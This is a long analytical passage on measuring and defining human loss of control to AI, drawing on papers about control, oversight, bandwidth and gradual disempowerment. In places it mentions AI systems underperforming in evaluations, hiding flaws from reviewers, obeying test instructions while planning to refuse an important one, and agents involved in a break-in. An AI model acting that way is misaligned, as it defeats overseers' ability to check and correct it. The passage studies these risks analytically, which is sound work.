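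They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on a logarithmic scale where $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each doubling of an event's cost adds about two points to its score. Events below $1.4 billion, or 62 points, are "deviations". Costlier events are "bounded" loss of control if people can still contain them, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71, so none of them is a deviation, and four are human extinction.

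Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes of the graph, so it can't separate a terrible event that ends in a day from a milder one that nobody can stop. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because they consider it too uncertain, and cost would be a poor measure of it anyway. If AI systems took every important decision away from people and doubled the world's output, the economic cost would be negative. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could measure severity by health or wellbeing, but people who have lost their say may still be healthy and content.

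### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to keep doing. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Wanting the sun to rise isn't control, because it rises regardless, and neither is winning a lottery once, because the winner can't do it reliably. Control over a field isn't enough to feed a farmer who can't cook, even after a great harvest.

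They list four requirements. Suppose the city has a million people, and its council wants every household to be able to buy enough food.

The council has to be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked council can't set any, but even a council that can set goals may be unable to change them later. Suppose it has told its ordering system to keep wheat bread cheap, and then a drought destroys most of the wheat while rice remains plentiful. The city can still feed everyone if it gives up on wheat. But if it has spent its whole budget on software that can buy only wheat, or if the software runs where nobody can change it, the city will fail at its major goal of feeding everyone because it can't abandon the minor goal of cheap wheat bread.

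Control also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, repeated over and over. A council dealing with a milk shortage, for example, may rely on sales data from a supermarket app, which leaves out pensioners who pay cash at market stalls. It may see the shortage clearly but face so many possible responses that it chooses none. Or it may choose well and send milk, which then spoils during three days in a hot lorry.

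Requisite variety, a term from Ashby's law, is the capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise. The city may have enough lorries to cope with the closure of any one depot but not of three at once. Chin and colleagues distinguish the capacity a system has from the capacity it will actually use. A full emergency warehouse, for example, is no help if the rules forbid anyone to open it. The surroundings can also become harder to handle. If automated accounts start placing 50,000 fake orders a day and staff can check only 2,000, the staff will catch at most 4% of the fake orders.

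The last requirement is that the parts of the system pursue goals that fit the whole. If the council judges its buyers on how little food they waste, they might order almost nothing. A haulier paid for each crate it scans may scan the crates and leave them in the yard. Both meet their own targets while the city runs short of food. Present and future needs can also conflict, as when a farmer in a famine eats all the stored grain and has none left to plant.

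The four requirements overlap, so one accident can count as a failure of more than one. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. The seal lacked the variety to cope with the cold, and the shuttle flew that morning because the aim of launching often conflicted with the aim of launching safely.

Requiring people to set their own goals can reveal losses of control that goal attainment misses. In Foster's example, the chieftain who changes what Jill wants doesn't lower her individual power. Chin and colleagues can count this change as a loss if her new career no longer serves her own higher aims, but they don't offer a way to measure that.

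Their definition also has a gap. Taken literally, it puts a prisoner in control if all he wants is to finish his chapter before lights-out, because he sets an attainable goal and reliably achieves it. Anyone else could regain control just by wanting less. Chin and colleagues also define being in control of a particular goal, which works better here. By that definition, the prisoner controls whether he finishes the chapter, but not whether he sees his daughter on Sunday. This is close to goal attainment, but their formal version is yes-or-no, while attainment is a probability.

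### Losing control at one level, or without anyone gaining it

Chin and colleagues sort goals into levels, from everyday operations up through tactics and strategy to ideals. Losing control at one level doesn't always mean losing it at the levels above. If a lorry slides into a ditch, the city loses control of one delivery, but another lorry can bring the bread. If an earthquake blocks every road, the city loses control of its food supply. By their account, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, the survivors, who lost their luggage and didn't arrive on time, still met the higher goal of staying alive.

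Control also depends on whose goals are in question. A driver who steals a lorryload of food is in control, while the company that employs him has lost control of the delivery.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Fake evidence takes little effort to generate and a lot to check, so AI can overwhelm a court without deciding any cases. The fake orders overwhelm the council's staff in the same way. Shah and colleagues' formula for empowerment also allows for this, because interference lowers an agent's empowerment whether or not it benefits whoever causes it.

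The payments company Klarna is a real example on a smaller scale. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, against about eleven for its human staff. The company cut its workforce, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and its chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far. The assistant handled common requests quickly but lacked the variety to handle rare ones, so the harm occurred without it seizing anything. Klarna could recover by hiring people again, so the episode ranks low on Stix and colleagues' scale of persistence.

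Recovery is harder if many organizations fail together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business API access to large language models by late 2025. A fault in one of their models may affect thousands of firms on the same day, and the affected firms can't borrow capacity from one another.

The paper's conclusion that AI far below superintelligence already causes losses of control is true on its definition, but that definition is very broad. Missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections all count as losses of control for someone. The conclusion therefore isn't evidence that AI systems are about to escape human constraint. Whether a given loss matters depends on how severe it is and whether people can recover from it.

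### Meaningful human control

A person can be formally in charge of a machine without meaningfully controlling it. This worry became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase caught on in international talks, partly because governments that disagreed about much else could accept it, but it didn't specify what would make control meaningful. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light turns green is a human in the loop, but he may not know what he is shooting at.

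The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

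Suppose a machine inspects grain arriving at the city's port. It meets the tracking condition if it rejects grain for the reasons people care about, such as poisonous mould, and continues to do so when a new kind of mould appears. It fails if it has learned to reject grain from certain countries because their shipments used to be mouldy. A machine can meet the condition without anyone watching its decisions, and having an operator approve every shipment does not guarantee that it will.

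Part of tracking can be measured. An auditor could add mould to some samples, leave others clean, and calculate the mutual information between the mould and the machine's verdict. But a machine that accepted all the bad grain and rejected all the good would get a perfect score, like the rewired buttons, so the auditor also has to check that the machine rejects the mouldy samples and accepts the clean ones. Tracing does not depend on information flow, because two identical machines have identical channels from mould to verdict even if a trained inspector answers for one and nobody answers for the other.

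Chin and colleagues describe a case in which human reviewers did little good. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Generative AI had allegedly produced the slogan, which many people read as mocking the democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so even careful reviewers would not have caught it. The company fired its chief executive, but assigning blame afterwards does not satisfy tracing, which requires a person who understood the risk beforehand.

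### Measuring a human operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much of a joint result is due to the human. It breaks the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. People and machines may share any of these stages, and information passes from each variable to the others. The human's responsibility therefore depends on how the designers divided the work between people and machines.

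For a single final decision, a simple ratio captures the idea:

human share = H(Z|M) / H(Z)

Z is the decision and M is everything the machine contributes. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that remains once M is known. Suppose the machine at the port recommends rejecting half of all shipments and a human inspector makes the final decision. If she always follows the recommendation, the ratio, which is her share of control, is zero. If she overrides one recommendation in a thousand, reversing rejections and approvals equally often, her share is 1.1%. If she overrides one in ten, it is 47%.

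The last figure is high because random decisions raise the ratio as much as judgement does. An inspector who overrides one recommendation in ten at random also gets 47%, and one who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets 100%. An inspector who studies every shipment and always reaches the same conclusion as the machine gets zero, even if they would have overruled it had it been wrong.

The ratio can also understate a person's causal role. Suppose the inspector never looks at the machine's recommendation, and each is right nine times in ten, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of shipments, so the machine's recommendation predicts her decision fairly well, and her share is only 68%. But unplugging the machine would change none of her decisions. To find her causal share, an analyst would have to randomize the machine's recommendations and see whether her decisions changed with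 them.

Even an inspector with a large share of control may gradually lose the skill to use it well. Chin and colleagues report an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people practised fraction problems, some with an AI assistant. When the researchers withdrew the assistant without warning, those who had used it solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had it. This was a short arithmetic test, so it is weak evidence about inspectors with years of experience. But an inspector who can no longer recognize mould herself has no basis for overriding the machine, even if she still has the right to.

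### Whether there was any control to lose

Some critics reject the idea of losing control. According to Chin and colleagues, Edward Lee argues that we can't lose control because we never had it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, two theorists of social systems, who call control a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec hold that a society or an economy runs by its own logic, and that outsiders can disturb it but not direct it.

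Chin and colleagues reply that this disagreement is largely about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which Chin and colleagues would call control if it reliably produced the results people wanted. A shepherd with a dog can get the flock into the right field without commanding each sheep. The theory that outsiders can only disturb a system also gives us no way to distinguish a government that can usually bring down inflation from one that can't.

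Humanity as a whole has controlled some outcomes but not others. People discovered that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering. This is a complete control loop on a planetary scale. Global temperature better supports Lee's claim that "humanity never had control", because millions of people changed it without anyone choosing the change.

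The objection is more useful as a warning about the starting point from which loss is measured. Suppose that, out of 100 things people care about, they could once reliably achieve 30 and can now achieve 10. They have lost 20, or 1.58 bits of individual power. Measuring from an imaginary past of total control would put the loss at 90.

Another objection is that control isn't always worth keeping. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that self-control is usually good, whereas control over other people, as in slavery, is not. He infers that some forms of control over AI systems may not be good either. In a reply, Vacek argues for control over AI that is limited yet considerable. If Nyholm is right, a measure that adds up everyone's control includes some that should be lost. When a slaveholder has to free the people he owns, his power falls and theirs rises. Heitzig and Potham's total would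 usually rise too, because it gives more weight to the weak. But their formula doesn't account for the wrongness of owning people, so it would treat the slaveholder's loss of power the same way as a rich man's loss of his yacht.

### The prisoner and the president

A prisoner and a president who are both advanced typists can each type about 36,000 bits in an hour. But if the prisoner can affect nothing outside his cell except which of four dinners he gets, at most two of his 36,000 bits can make a difference there. The president can affect more because other people carry out what she types.

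Suppose AI systems took over every government, company and army but left people alive, housed and fed. People would still talk, cook and play video games, so at 10 bits per second for every waking person, humanity's total behavioural throughput would still be at most about 50 gigabits per second. It might even rise, because a night watchman who lost his job to a machine and took up Tetris would produce more bits than he did at work. Behavioural throughput depends on how many people are awake and what they are doing. It would fall in a plague or when people sleep late, but it can't be used to detect a takeover that leaves people alive and busy.

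Losing control weakens the link from people's choices to the outcomes they want. In the referendum of 8 billion voters, one bit of information passes from the ballots to the law. After a takeover, the ballots carry as much information as before, but none of it affects the outcome, because the machines file the ballots and do what they had already planned.

If the task were defined as changing the law, throughput would drop to zero after the takeover, because differences between ballots would no longer matter to the task. But to calculate this, an analyst would first have to find out whether ballots still affect laws, and would detect the takeover from that measurement rather than from throughput.

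Other measures could register it, with varying reliability.

| Measure | After a takeover that leaves people alive and comfortable | What could hide the change |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural throughput | Stays the same or rises | It doesn't include effects |
| Economic cost | May be negative | Output can grow without people having a say |
| Optimisation power | May rise | It scores good outcomes, whoever causes them |
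| Empowerment | Falls, if it covers public affairs over a long period | Many trivial options remain |
| Information from votes to laws | Falls to zero if machines ignore the votes | Machines may shape how people vote |
| Individual power | Falls for goals the machines block | Those goals may be missing from the list |
| Decisive coalitions | All-human ones disappear | The formal rules may stay in place |

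Individual power looks like the best candidate because it can reflect a loss that people have got used to, but individual scores can miss control that people have only together, as with the committee of five. In a vote of 8 billion people, a woman who assumes that the others vote at random can expect to get the result she wants 50.0004% of the time. After the takeover, if the machines' decision is as likely to suit her as not, she can expect to get it 50% of the time. Everyone's score barely changes, although together they have lost control over everything the vote could decide.

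A measure that detects this loss has to apply to groups. If the majority always got its way before control was lost and gets its way half the time afterwards, its goal attainment falls from 100% to 50%. Where there are written rules, looking at which coalitions are decisive shows a similar loss, but goal attainment also captures cases where a parliament still passes laws and no machine obeys them.

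Chin and colleagues cite a distinction by Bales that shows why the choice of goals matters. AI systems might disempower people by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get desirable things, or by taking the key role in determining humanity's future. In the last case, people might keep every private comfort, and a list of goals covering only food, homes and friends would then show no loss. To capture the loss, the list has to include goals such as replacing whoever is in charge.

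Attainment of that kind is hard to measure without someone trying to change things, because a population that never tries looks much the same whether or not it could succeed. Suppose a city council randomly picks 20 instructions, such as changing a bus route or shutting down one of its AI systems for an hour, and all 20 take effect. The council can then be 95% confident that more than 86% of such instructions work. But that holds only for instructions like those it tried, and for systems that behave the same way when nobody is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere. A system that planned to refuse one important instruction could also obey all 20 test instructions.

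## Arguments from human bandwidth to loss of control to AI

The estimate that humanity acts at between 80 and 400 gigabits per second raises the questions of how much AI systems now produce and whether people lose control once machines produce more. Several arguments start from human slowness and conclude that machines will end up in control. They rely on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

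### How much AI services produce

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. That is about 1.2 billion per second.

Converting tokens to bits raises the same problem as converting the typist's keystrokes. At one bit per character, a token carries about 4 bits. A model that chooses among 131,000 tokens could convey up to 17 bits with each, but only if every token were always equally likely, which would make the text gibberish. Google's total is therefore between 4.9 and 21 gigabits per second. The lower figure is better to compare with humanity's 80 gigabits per second, because the typist's 10 bits per second also assumes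 one bit per character. On that basis, Google's models process about 6% as many bits as people produce.

The share has probably risen since. Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, handled 19 billion tokens a minute in May. By October it handled nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If the rest of Google's traffic grew at the same rate, the total is now about 8 gigabits per second at 4 bits per token. Other AI companies' traffic would add to this.

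But most of these tokens may be input that the models read rather than output that they write, and Pichai's figure doesn't separate the two. A coding agent (a model that works through a programming task step by step) may have to reread 50,000 tokens of existing code at each of 20 steps, and write 500 tokens each time. In total, it reads a million tokens and writes 10,000, so about 1% of what it processes is output. A chatbot answering a one-line question writes far more than it reads. The table shows how much the split matters for Google's total in May.

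| Share of tokens that the models write | Gigabits/s at 4 bits per token | Gigabits/s at 17 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9 | 21 |
| One in ten | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| One in a hundred | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even the top row is well below 80 gigabits per second, so on these figures the claim that machines already produce more than people isn't true of Google's language models. But if Google's traffic kept growing by 40% every three months, tokens read and written together would pass 80 gigabits per second around the middle of 2028.

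It is hard to see why anything important would change on that day, because a program that picked tokens at random would score the full 17 bits for each one without controlling anything. The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026) calls token use a reasonable proxy for overall AI activity but a weak signal of usefulness, and it is an even weaker signal of control.

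### Whose choices a prompted answer expresses

A tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord and get the boiler repaired by Friday. Her request has 60 characters, or about 60 bits. The letter has 300 words, or about 1,500 bits. The data-processing inequality implies that the letter can reflect at most 60 bits of her choices in the request, so at least 1,440 bits must come from elsewhere.

Some of the 1,440 bits come from the text the model learned from and from the company that trained it, and some may come from the random numbers the software uses to pick among likely words. If the software always picks the most likely word, anyone who has the model and the request can predict the whole letter. The letter then gives that person no information, just as the digits of π give none to someone with a program that computes them.

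A predictable model can still control things, just as a driver who predictably stops at red lights still controls the car. A better test of control than predictability is to change one input at a time and see what happens to the result. Suppose a tenant has a model write to her landlord asking for a boiler repair by Friday. If a rival company's model would write a different letter that also gets the boiler repaired by then, the choice of model hardly matters to her. If she had asked for a rent reduction instead, the landlord would have received a different demand. She therefore controls what the letter asks for, although she chose almost none of its words.

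If she instead asks the chatbot which of eight plumbers to hire, the answer is a name, perhaps three tokens long. Choosing one of eight options takes up to three bits, and none of them need come from her. The model decides much more than in the previous case, even though its output is much shorter.

*OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, describes a Decisions API that has a model choose from preset options in a fraction of a second. A lender that used such a service to approve or refuse a million loans a day would get at most a million bits of decisions from it, or about 12 bits per second. That is about as much as one typist produces, and it would be negligible in any count of Google's output, but it would determine whether each of the million applicants got a loan.

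### Snails on the highway

Zheng and Meister argue that roads, bridges and junctions suit creatures that act at 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they write, we can rebuild this infrastructure for machines that think at kilobits per second. People will then have to keep out, just as snails should avoid highways.

In one sense, machines have already reached that speed. 赛博禅心 reports that OpenAI's fastest service for its GPT-6 Astra model writes up to 300 tokens per second, at six times the standard price. At 4 bits per token, that is 1.2 kilobits per second, or the output of 120 typists. The service can write about as many words in a second as a person reads in a minute.

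However, speed alone doesn't decide who is in charge. A chief executive with 10,000 employees is also much slower than the group she directs. If everyone in the firm acts at 10 bits per second, her staff together act 10,000 times as fast as she does. She still directs them by setting goals, reading reports and dismissing managers who fail. Snails didn't commission the highway, can't close it and have no comparable way to direct motorists.

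How often a business owner has to check her AI agents' work depends much more on how fast mistakes grow than on how fast the agents write. The data-rate theorem shows the dependence on error growth for simple systems. A stock-control agent that orders slightly too much flour may take weeks to fill a warehouse, so a weekly look at the shelves is enough. An agent with access to the firm's bank account could empty it in a second, before she could read any record of what it was doing. A daily spending limit would cap the loss. Setting one takes only a few bits of information, and it works however fast the agent acts, provided the bank enforces it and the agent can't change it.

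Some products already work this way. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as agents that keep working after an initial instruction and can hand parts of the job to other agents. Users can set rules and permissions and require confirmation before certain actions. If a Dot takes 1,000 actions in a day and asks the user to confirm 20, her answers carry at most 20 bits. That may be enough if the 20 include every action she would have wanted to stop. If the Dot has to judge which actions fall under her rules, she also depends on that judgement.

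The comparison with a chief executive is also too reassuring because her employees are separate people. If she orders a fraud, somebody may refuse, and if one department hides its losses, another may report them. Ten thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake or all fail to report it. She also has years of experience with how people cheat and tire, but less with how AI systems go wrong.

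Waiting for human approval also slows a firm down. If software can settle a purchase in 0.3 seconds and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it, the firm could have made 100 purchases in the time it took to approve one. Where being first matters, a rival that doesn't wait for approval will usually win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that companies that keep strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. In this case, people would give up control because keeping it puts them at a competitive disadvantage, even though they are able to exercise it.

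Rules can remove that pressure where somebody can enforce them. Zheng and Meister mention that StarCraft tournaments admit software players only if they slow their actions to a rate humans can sustain. Tournament organisers can exclude cheats, but nobody has that authority over all armies or over firms in different countries. So human slowness becomes dangerous mainly when mistakes are fast and irreversible, or when competitors can't agree to wait.

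### A faster link to the brain

The idea that a powerful human mind sits behind a narrow outlet is older than today's chatbots. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compared people and computers by a ratio that he called the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence assumed that a human performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would require, and communicates about 100 bits per second. The ratio of computation to communication is therefore about 10¹⁶. For a desktop computer that performs 10 billion operations and communicates a billion bits per second, it is 10. Lawrence compared the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, which can put very little of its power on the road.

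The ratio depends heavily on which output channel one measures. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) to write each token performs about 200 billion operations per token. At 4 bits per token, the ratio is 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per bit, so by this measure the model is far more "locked in" than Lawrence's desktop computer, even though its hardware has fast network connections. The human figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

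Lawrence argued that people make up for their limited bandwidth by understanding each other, and he didn't conclude that they need more bandwidth. For example, a man who knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and puts the kettle on for her favourite drink. When she hears the kettle, she knows he has understood that her mother is dead. The sound carries almost no information, but it is enough because they know each other so well. Lawrence was worried about machines that could steer people without their noticing.

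In 2018, Elon Musk said he had founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow. He said a high-bandwidth link would let people be "symbiotic with AI". His argument works only if people form thoughts faster than their bodies can express them, and if transmitting those thoughts through an implant would let them keep up with machines.

Zheng and Meister reject the first assumption. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. They call the feeling of a richer inner stream the "Musk illusion". Because we could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though we could do them all at once, but we do them one at a time. The blindfold cubing example supports their view, since the cubers spent nearly as long taking in the cube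 as turning it.

Existing implants don't settle the question. In the studies that Zheng and Meister cite, paralysed people wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting (1.5 bits per second) and spoke up to 62 words a minute through a speech decoder (about 5 bits per second). These are great gains for someone who can't speak, but well below the rate of able-bodied speech. The results reflect the limits of early devices in a few patients, so a supporter of Musk could say that better devices will do better.

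Jiang separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals an implant can record, how many brain states a computer can distinguish in them, and how much of that the user confirms she means to express. The number of recorded signals can grow enormously without much increase in what the user confirms. More electrodes may reduce errors, and prediction can save the user from spelling out every word, but she still has to accept or reject the computer's suggestions.

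The brain prepares many actions that a person never takes. Someone reading a rude email may half form a furious reply before deciding on a polite one. An implant that sent whatever her brain had prepared would convey more bits but give her less control over what she sends. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side channel, a leak from which an observer learns things that nobody meant to reveal. The implant might detect a preference before its user is willing to state it, which could give the company that runs the implant more influence over her.

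Jiang leaves open whether people form plans faster than they act, but gives one reason to doubt it. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their brain rhythms hardly changed. The brain may run at the pace of the muscles it controls. Jiang offers this as an intuition, and it doesn't rule out modest gains.

Even a large gain in bandwidth wouldn't achieve what Musk wants. An implant that raised its user's rate from 10 to 100 bits per second would still leave her a twelfth as fast as one fast Astra stream, and a company can run thousands of streams at once. Implants would at best postpone the loss of control if keeping it required matching the machines' rate, and they may be unnecessary if it requires only good goals and reliable checks.

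### More text than anyone can check

The argument from oversight is more practical. People need to check what AI systems do in order to control them, but the systems produce far more than people can read. Kulveit and colleagues expect that close oversight of AI labour may fail because the labour will be too fast, large in scale and complex.

A person reading non-fiction at 238 words per minute would need about 57 colleagues to keep up with one Astra stream at full speed. Pichai says Google's internal AI tools for software developers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. If all that were English prose, almost 20 million people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. If only 1% of it was newly written, reading that part would still take about 200,000 people, and code is slower to read than prose.

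AI agents also write to each other. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files around their July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

However, people check large organisations by sampling their work rather than reading all of it. A reviewer who wants to know whether at least 1% of an agent's changes to a program are harmful can read 300 changes picked at random. If the rate is 1%, and she can recognise a harmful change when she sees it, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same 300 are enough whether the agent made ten thousand changes or ten million, so this check doesn't get slower as output grows.

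Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one change in a million lets a thief into the bank's systems, her sample of 300 has only a 0.03% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about three million changes. An agent hiding a flaw would also try to make it look harmless, so she might read the right change and still miss it.

For these cases people have to use other tools. Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A railway timetable may take weeks to draw up, but a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same track at the same time. Permissions can keep an agent out of the bank's systems altogether. Another AI system can read every change, but a second reviewer adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one reviewer misses 10% of the harmful changes and a second, independent one misses 10% of those the first missed,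 1% get through. If the second is a copy that misses the same changes as the first, 10% get through.

Volume therefore measures how much checking people would have to do if they read everything, but not how much control they have. Figures on who does the work don't measure control either. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The work remained under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If those models tend to overrate Claude's part, the figure will be too high. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large the error is.

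Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff still control the work. A professor whose students lead a quarter of her laboratory's projects has delegated a lot, but she may still choose the topics, spot bad results and cancel a project. Her control would be in doubt if she stopped doing these things, or if her attempts had no effect. To show whether its staff still have this kind of control, Anthropic would have to publish how often they reject or redirect Claude's work, and how many serious mistakes they discover only later.

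Reviewers may also not act on what they find. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, the blogger thezvi asks what good human oversight does if the overseers know that they can't make good decisions and that they will probably lose their jobs if they argue or slow things down. More reading time wouldn't help such reviewers, who would need an employer that wanted objections.

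### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. A government that let its population starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army. Kulveit and colleagues think we easily overlook this second reason because we have never seen an economy or state that didn't need people.

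In their example from the economy, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her for her own work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy in the United States, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most of that 60% would go to whoever owned or ran them. People would then have less to spend, and producers would have less reason to make what people want.

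Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking across nearly all tasks, including new ones. The change could also reinforce itself. A student who expects machines to do the accounts in ten years has less reason to train as an accountant, and a firm has less reason to train her, so there are fewer good accountants when firms later choose between people and machines.

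States could change in a similar way. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. Change in one system may then drive change in the others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion.

The result might be comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. They argue that the process could become effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction. thezvi emphasises that this process doesn't require AI systems to disobey, revolt or conspire.

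People can lose control to machines that are slower than they are. If machines acted at 5 bits per second, half the speed of a typist, but cost a tenth as much as a worker, a mill would still replace its workers, and they would lose the power to stop production by walking out. If the machines instead acted at a billion bits per second but broke down unless local workers tended them every hour, the workers could bargain hard despite being a hundred million times slower. In both cases, the workers' power depends on whether the mill can run without them. Losing their jobs doesn't change their behavioural throughput, and neither does a takeover that leaves people alive and busy.

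In thezvi's paraphrase, the economist Tyler Cowen has objected that humans will own AI systems and therefore control them. If that is right, people still receive the income from machines and can spend it. An owner needs very few bits to sell her shares, replace the management or switch the machines off.

According to thezvi, many owners will choose to let their systems act on their own, because systems that wait for human instructions will lose to those that don't. This is plausible in a fast market, but an owner who lets her system act alone may keep the right to resume control. To use that right, she would need courts that enforce it and a business that could survive without the system. Neither writer offers evidence that settles what would happen.

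Cowen's objection is also less reassuring for people who own nothing. Suppose a town of 1,000 people produces 100 units of goods a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to ten owners. Machines then take all the jobs, output doubles, and the owners receive all 200 units. Humans still own everything, so humanity as a whole hasn't lost control to machines, but 990 people now depend on the owners' generosity or on a government willing to tax the owners.

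Governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who often do well. This counts against any simple rule that institutions serve only those who are useful to them. But pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and they vote in states that depend on those workers. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when it needs none of them to work or fight.

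thezvi disagrees slightly with Kulveit and colleagues here, because he doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He thinks that ordinary people have little effective influence even now, and that what influence they have comes from what they could do if pushed too far, such as rebelling or not turning up for work. A tax on AI profits that paid everyone a good income would replace their wages but not that threat. They would have to rely on voting to keep the payments coming, and on officials or machines to carry out what they voted for.
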